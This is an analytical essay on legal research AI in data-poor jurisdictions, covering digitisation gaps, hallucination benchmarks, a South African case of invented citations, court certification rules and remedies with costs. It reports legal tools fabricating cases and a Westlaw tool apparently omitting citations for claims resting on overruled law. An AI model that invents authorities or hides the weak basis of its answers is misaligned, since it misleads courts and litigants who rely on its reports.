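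Some scripts and spelling systems make text recognition harder. In Yorùbá, *ọkọ* means "husband" and *ọkọ̀* means "vehicle", so losing a small mark can change the meaning. The script used for Amharic has more than 200 characters, many of which differ by a single stroke. A misread name usually makes a real document harder to find, but a misread date or section number can seem to confirm a false claim. Readers therefore need the page image next to the text.

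One objection to free publication is that government printers would lose income from selling gazettes. Badeva-Bright argues that this income is small, and that better-informed businesses contribute more to the government than the sales do. Even if that is true, the benefit goes to the treasury, not the printer. Copyright can also be an obstacle. Publishers may own the summaries in their law reports even where nobody owns the judge's words. A newspaper from 1998 is usually still in copyright, and its publisher may no longer exist to give permission.

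Privacy is a harder problem when court judgments go online. A paper judgment about a divorce or an HIV diagnosis is public, but few people will travel to read it. Once it is online, an employer can find it by searching for a name. Courts can replace names with initials, as in the South African case *FJL v TGO*, though a reader then needs the citation or the facts to find the judgment. Websites can also stop general search engines from indexing judgments while keeping their own search open. This protects the people named, but it hides the judgments from chatbots that rely on a general web search.

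### Retrieval from a legal collection

A retrieval-augmented generation tool searches a digitised collection for passages relevant to the user's question, then gives the question and passages to a language model, which writes an answer. If the answer links to those passages, the user can check it without a separate search.

In the best-known test of such tools, reported in *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put just over 200 questions on US law to three commercial products between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, although LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free". Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third of the questions. All three did better than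 GPT-4 without retrieval.

The links mostly led to real documents, which is why the errors were hard to notice. Lexis+ AI presented a Californian precedent as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. Westlaw's tool described a policy on virtual property as a court's, but according to the judgment it belonged to the defendant, a games company. Both links led to genuine judgments on the right subject.

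Of the three tools, Ask Practical Law AI may be the most similar to one built for a country with few published judgments, because it could search only articles by the publisher's own lawyers. It gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, either declining to answer or giving no source. Nearly half of its remaining answers were hallucinated. Its small collection therefore made the tool less useful without making those remaining answers reliable.

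Newer tests give mixed results. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested legal research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws that existed, and half of the laws that Westlaw's tool reported did not exist.

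STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped develop, scored 83%. It keeps each provision together with its definitions and cross-references. When the researchers checked its apparent errors, they found that many were due to gaps in the answer key, which government lawyers had spent six months compiling. STARA's corrected score was 92%, but the researchers did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs.

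A complete collection does not prevent errors either. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight experimental systems on the EU's data protection regulation in English and a national civil code in French. Depending on the system and the text, 8% to 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The search method affected the results as well as the model. On the EU regulation, GPT-5 made unsupported claims in 20% of answers with a keyword search and 36% with a search by meaning. Questions based on a mistaken premise, part of a separate set written by legal experts, produced high hallucination rates. This matters for people without lawyers, because Lou and Shin expect them to build popular misconceptions about the law into their questions.

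Lawyers make mistakes too. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four AI products, including ChatGPT, with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the products scored within four points of one another and at least matched the lawyers' accuracy. These tests used different tasks and definitions, so the scores do not form a trend. All of them concern legal systems with well-published laws. There is no obvious reason to expect a tool that makes errors with a full collection to make fewer with an incomplete one.

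### A tool "exclusively trained" on South African law

South African lawyers can buy tools built for their own legal system. In *Northbound Processing v South African Diamond and Precious Metals Regulator* (2025), a company went to court for a licence to refine precious metals. While drafting his judgment, Acting Judge DJ Smit found that two cases cited in the company's written argument did not exist. They supported points that could have decided the matter.

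The company's junior barrister first said that the wrong version of the document had been filed, and sent a corrected one. The opposing attorney then found two more incorrect citations in it. When the judge asked whether AI had invented the cases, the barrister said that it appeared so. He had used a subscription tool, Legal Genius, billed as "exclusively trained on South African legal judgments and legislation". He also blamed severe time pressure. The senior barrister had given the document only a "sense-check" before filing.

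Unlike retrieving local judgments, training a model on them may still leave it guessing about cases that its training text seldom mentions, and may mainly make the guesses look more local. Both invented cases had the neutral citations of real South African courts, and looking up the numbers would have exposed them.

The company won its licence anyway. Smit accepted that nobody had meant to mislead the court, but he referred the lawyers to the Legal Practice Council because even negligence of this kind can be serious misconduct.

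### What a tool should report when it finds nothing

A search tool can mislead users by presenting a gap in its collection as a fact about the law. Suppose someone had asked in January 2020 whether Botswana had amended an act in 2005, a year then missing from the free gazette collection. "The act has not been amended" would have been baseless, while "no amendment found in the gazettes for 1997–1999 and 2018" would have been accurate and shown the user which years to look for elsewhere.

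A useful reply names the courts or publications searched, the years they cover and the date of the last update. It also names the place most likely to hold the missing record, such as a court registry. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose judging legal answers partly by whether the tool has shown an authority to be unavailable, which would give developers a reason to include these details.

Current models often choose a wrong source when none of the options is right. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used a test in which a model reads a passage from a US judgment that cites another case, then picks the holding that case was cited for. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from elsewhere and made "none of these" the right answer. Six language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items.

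Demir also tested decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items. But it also answered "none of these" in 26% of items where the correct holding was present, while each of the language models did so in fewer than 8%.

Whether this extra caution is worthwhile depends on how complete the collection is. If it lacks the right authority for half of 1,000 questions, then at Demir's rates Jev would give about 38 fewer wrong citations than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious language model. But users would also see roughly 90 to 130 more false reports that nothing was found, or about three for each wrong citation avoided. If only 1% of the authorities were missing, they would see more than 200 such reports for each wrong citation avoided. The same setting could therefore suit an incomplete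 African collection but infuriate users of a nearly complete American one.

### Certificates and copies

Courts can also require lawyers to check what they file. In May, *Judiciary Moves to Regulate AI Use in Courtrooms* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that Kenya's draft AI policy would require a certificate of human verification with every AI-assisted filing. The main chapters of the Judiciary of Kenya's policy (2026) instead cover judges, court staff and suppliers. Judges and staff must verify AI output independently and take legal references from original sources. The policy leaves AI use in court proceedings to separate practice directions.

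Radio Generation's *Judiciary cracks down on AI-Generated court filings after fake citations emerge* describes a draft of those directions, which would require advocates to declare any use of AI and personally confirm every case, statute and regulation. These duties may not yet be in force. allAfrica's *CJ Koome Launches Five Justice Sector Reform Instruments* (2026) does not list the AI policy among the justice reforms that Kenya's chief justice launched in July 2026. South Africa's judiciary was still working on a draft policy in October, according to Mawson's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (2026).

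A certificate requires almost nothing from the court and makes a careless lawyer easier to punish, but it does not show that anyone checked properly. allAfrica's *High Court Cautions Against Misuse of AI in Legal Documents* describes a Kenyan litigant without a lawyer who had used AI for research. He told the court that he had verified everything himself, but his opponent still disputed the documents' integrity. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), an Indian study of overconfident models and students who rely on them too much, argues that placing a human in the process is not enough on its own.

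A duty to attach copies of cited cases is stronger than a certificate because the opponent and the judge can read the text for themselves. It adds little work for a lawyer who has read the case, and it forces one who took the case from a chatbot to look for it. If a judgment takes an hour to find, attaching a copy saves the opponent and the judge an hour each. It also helps expose misquotations, which a certificate may not. The copy should come with a link or a registry stamp, since a chatbot can produce a fake judgment as easily as a fake citation. Even a genuine copy does not show whether a later court has overruled the case.

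### Do certificates punish people without access?

The main objection to these duties is that they don't make records easier to reach. An advocate in Nairobi may be able to confirm eight recent cases online in under an hour, while an advocate who relies on a 1988 judgment held only in a distant registry might need a day for that one case. That second advocate could pay for the trip, drop a good argument or sign a certificate they can't honestly support.

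The objection is weaker for recent Kenyan cases, most of which anyone with an internet connection can find for free. Someone would also still have to do the work of checking if the duty were removed. Judges and court staff did most of the searching in the South African and Tanzanian cases of invented citations, although the person who filed a citation is best placed to know where it came from.

The case for making checking easier is much stronger for people without lawyers. The Supreme Court of Jamaica's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2025) applies to them as well as to lawyers. According to Radio Generation's *Court rules undisclosed AI drafting of pleadings violates fair trial*, a Kenyan judge went further than requiring checks and barred an applicant from filing any more machine-generated documents in any court unless Kenya passes a law that allows them.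 A ban like this prevents some false citations, but it also takes a drafting tool away from people who may have no other help.

A better certificate would let people state which authorities they had read in full, which they knew only from another source, and which they had searched for but not found. Courts could then punish people for false statements rather than for poor access to sources. The certificate should cover all citations, whether or not AI was involved, so that nobody gains by hiding the use of a chatbot. Demir reports that Texas is considering a similar proposal, under which anyone signing a filing would vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

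Courts can also move the work to whoever can do it most cheaply. When a bank sues a customer who has no lawyer, the bank's lawyers could supply copies of the cases cited by both sides. Free use of court libraries would help small firms like the one in *Mavundla*, whose head was unwilling to pay for copies. The court or the legal profession would pay for this access, but it would be of limited use to people who live a day's travel from the library.

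### Showing the evidence behind an answer

A tool can shorten each check by displaying the relevant paragraph next to each claim, so the user doesn't have to find it in a 40-page judgment. This also makes misquotations and wrong section numbers much easier to notice.

A paragraph can still mislead when read alone. In the case about virtual property, the quoted sentence was in the judgment, but it described the company's own announcement. The display should identify whose words the user is reading and give the court, the date and any known later ruling. Users also need a quick way to open the full text.

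Hiding doubtful sources makes checking harder. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. They suspected that the system added citations after writing the answer and left out citations to cases that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. This left users with no link to follow for the claims most likely to be wrong.

A tool can instead mark such claims as unverified. Specific labels work best. "No source found" and "source found, but later law not checked" call for different actions, while a general warning on every answer gives users no reason to check one claim before another. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a related approach to summaries of witness testimony, pointing out omissions as well as unsupported claims. Omissions are easy to miss without this help because the summary contains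 nothing to click on and check.

### Sending the hardest claims to local experts

Software can do a first check cheaply. In Demir's test, the models cost about 1 to 66 US cents per 1,000 questions. When Demir accepted the best language model's answer only if a decision model agreed, the number of wrong citations halved. A person would have to review the cases where the models disagreed.

Suppose the software sends 100 of 1,000 claims to experts who charge $9 per claim, close to the cost of assessing a health answer in the Rwandan study. The experts cost $900, an average of $0.90 across all 1,000 claims, compared with $9 if they checked every claim. However, they never see an error on which both models agree.

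To catch some of the errors that models share, a tool should also select claims for checking by the kind of record they need. Questions about unpublished rulings, a clinic's drug stock or a village school could go to someone with local access to the records, even if every model gives the same answer. That person might be a court clerk, a pharmacist or a librarian rather than a highly paid specialist.

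If a tool stores each checked answer with its source and date, later users can reuse it. A $9 check then costs nine cents per user if 100 users ask about the same ruling. Few individual users would pay for a check that mainly benefits the next 99, so a law society, health ministry or tool maker may have to fund it. This saving does not extend to private facts, because a check of one patient's file helps only that patient and should not be shared.

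The costs below are approximate and come from different settings, so they indicate scale rather than an exact ranking.

| Remedy | Cost per claim | Who pays | Errors it helps catch | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digitisation | High at first, then low if many people use the record | Donors, libraries, governments | Invented cases, wrong references, outdated statutes | Misread law, if users don't read the text |
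| Retrieval tool | Seconds, plus any subscription | Users or their employers | Claims that conflict with a linked source | Real sources misread by the tool, law outside the collection |
| Certificate | Minutes online, possibly days on paper | Person filing | Invented cases | Careless or false certificates |
| Attached copy | Little if the filer has the text, otherwise the cost of getting it | Person filing | Invented cases, misquotations | Overruled cases, forged copies |
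| Free library access | Travel and reading time | Court or profession, and the reader | Most errors in published law | Unpublished judgments |
| Source passage beside the claim | Seconds to minutes | Tool maker and reader | Misquotations, wrong section numbers | Missing context, later changes in the law |
| Automated comparison | Less than a tenth of a US cent | Tool maker | Citations that do not fit the claim | Errors the models share |
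| Local expert | About $9 for a health answer in Rwanda, or 20–40 minutes for a hard legal question | Tool maker, employer or public body | Misread law, unsuitable local advice | Claims for which no record exists |
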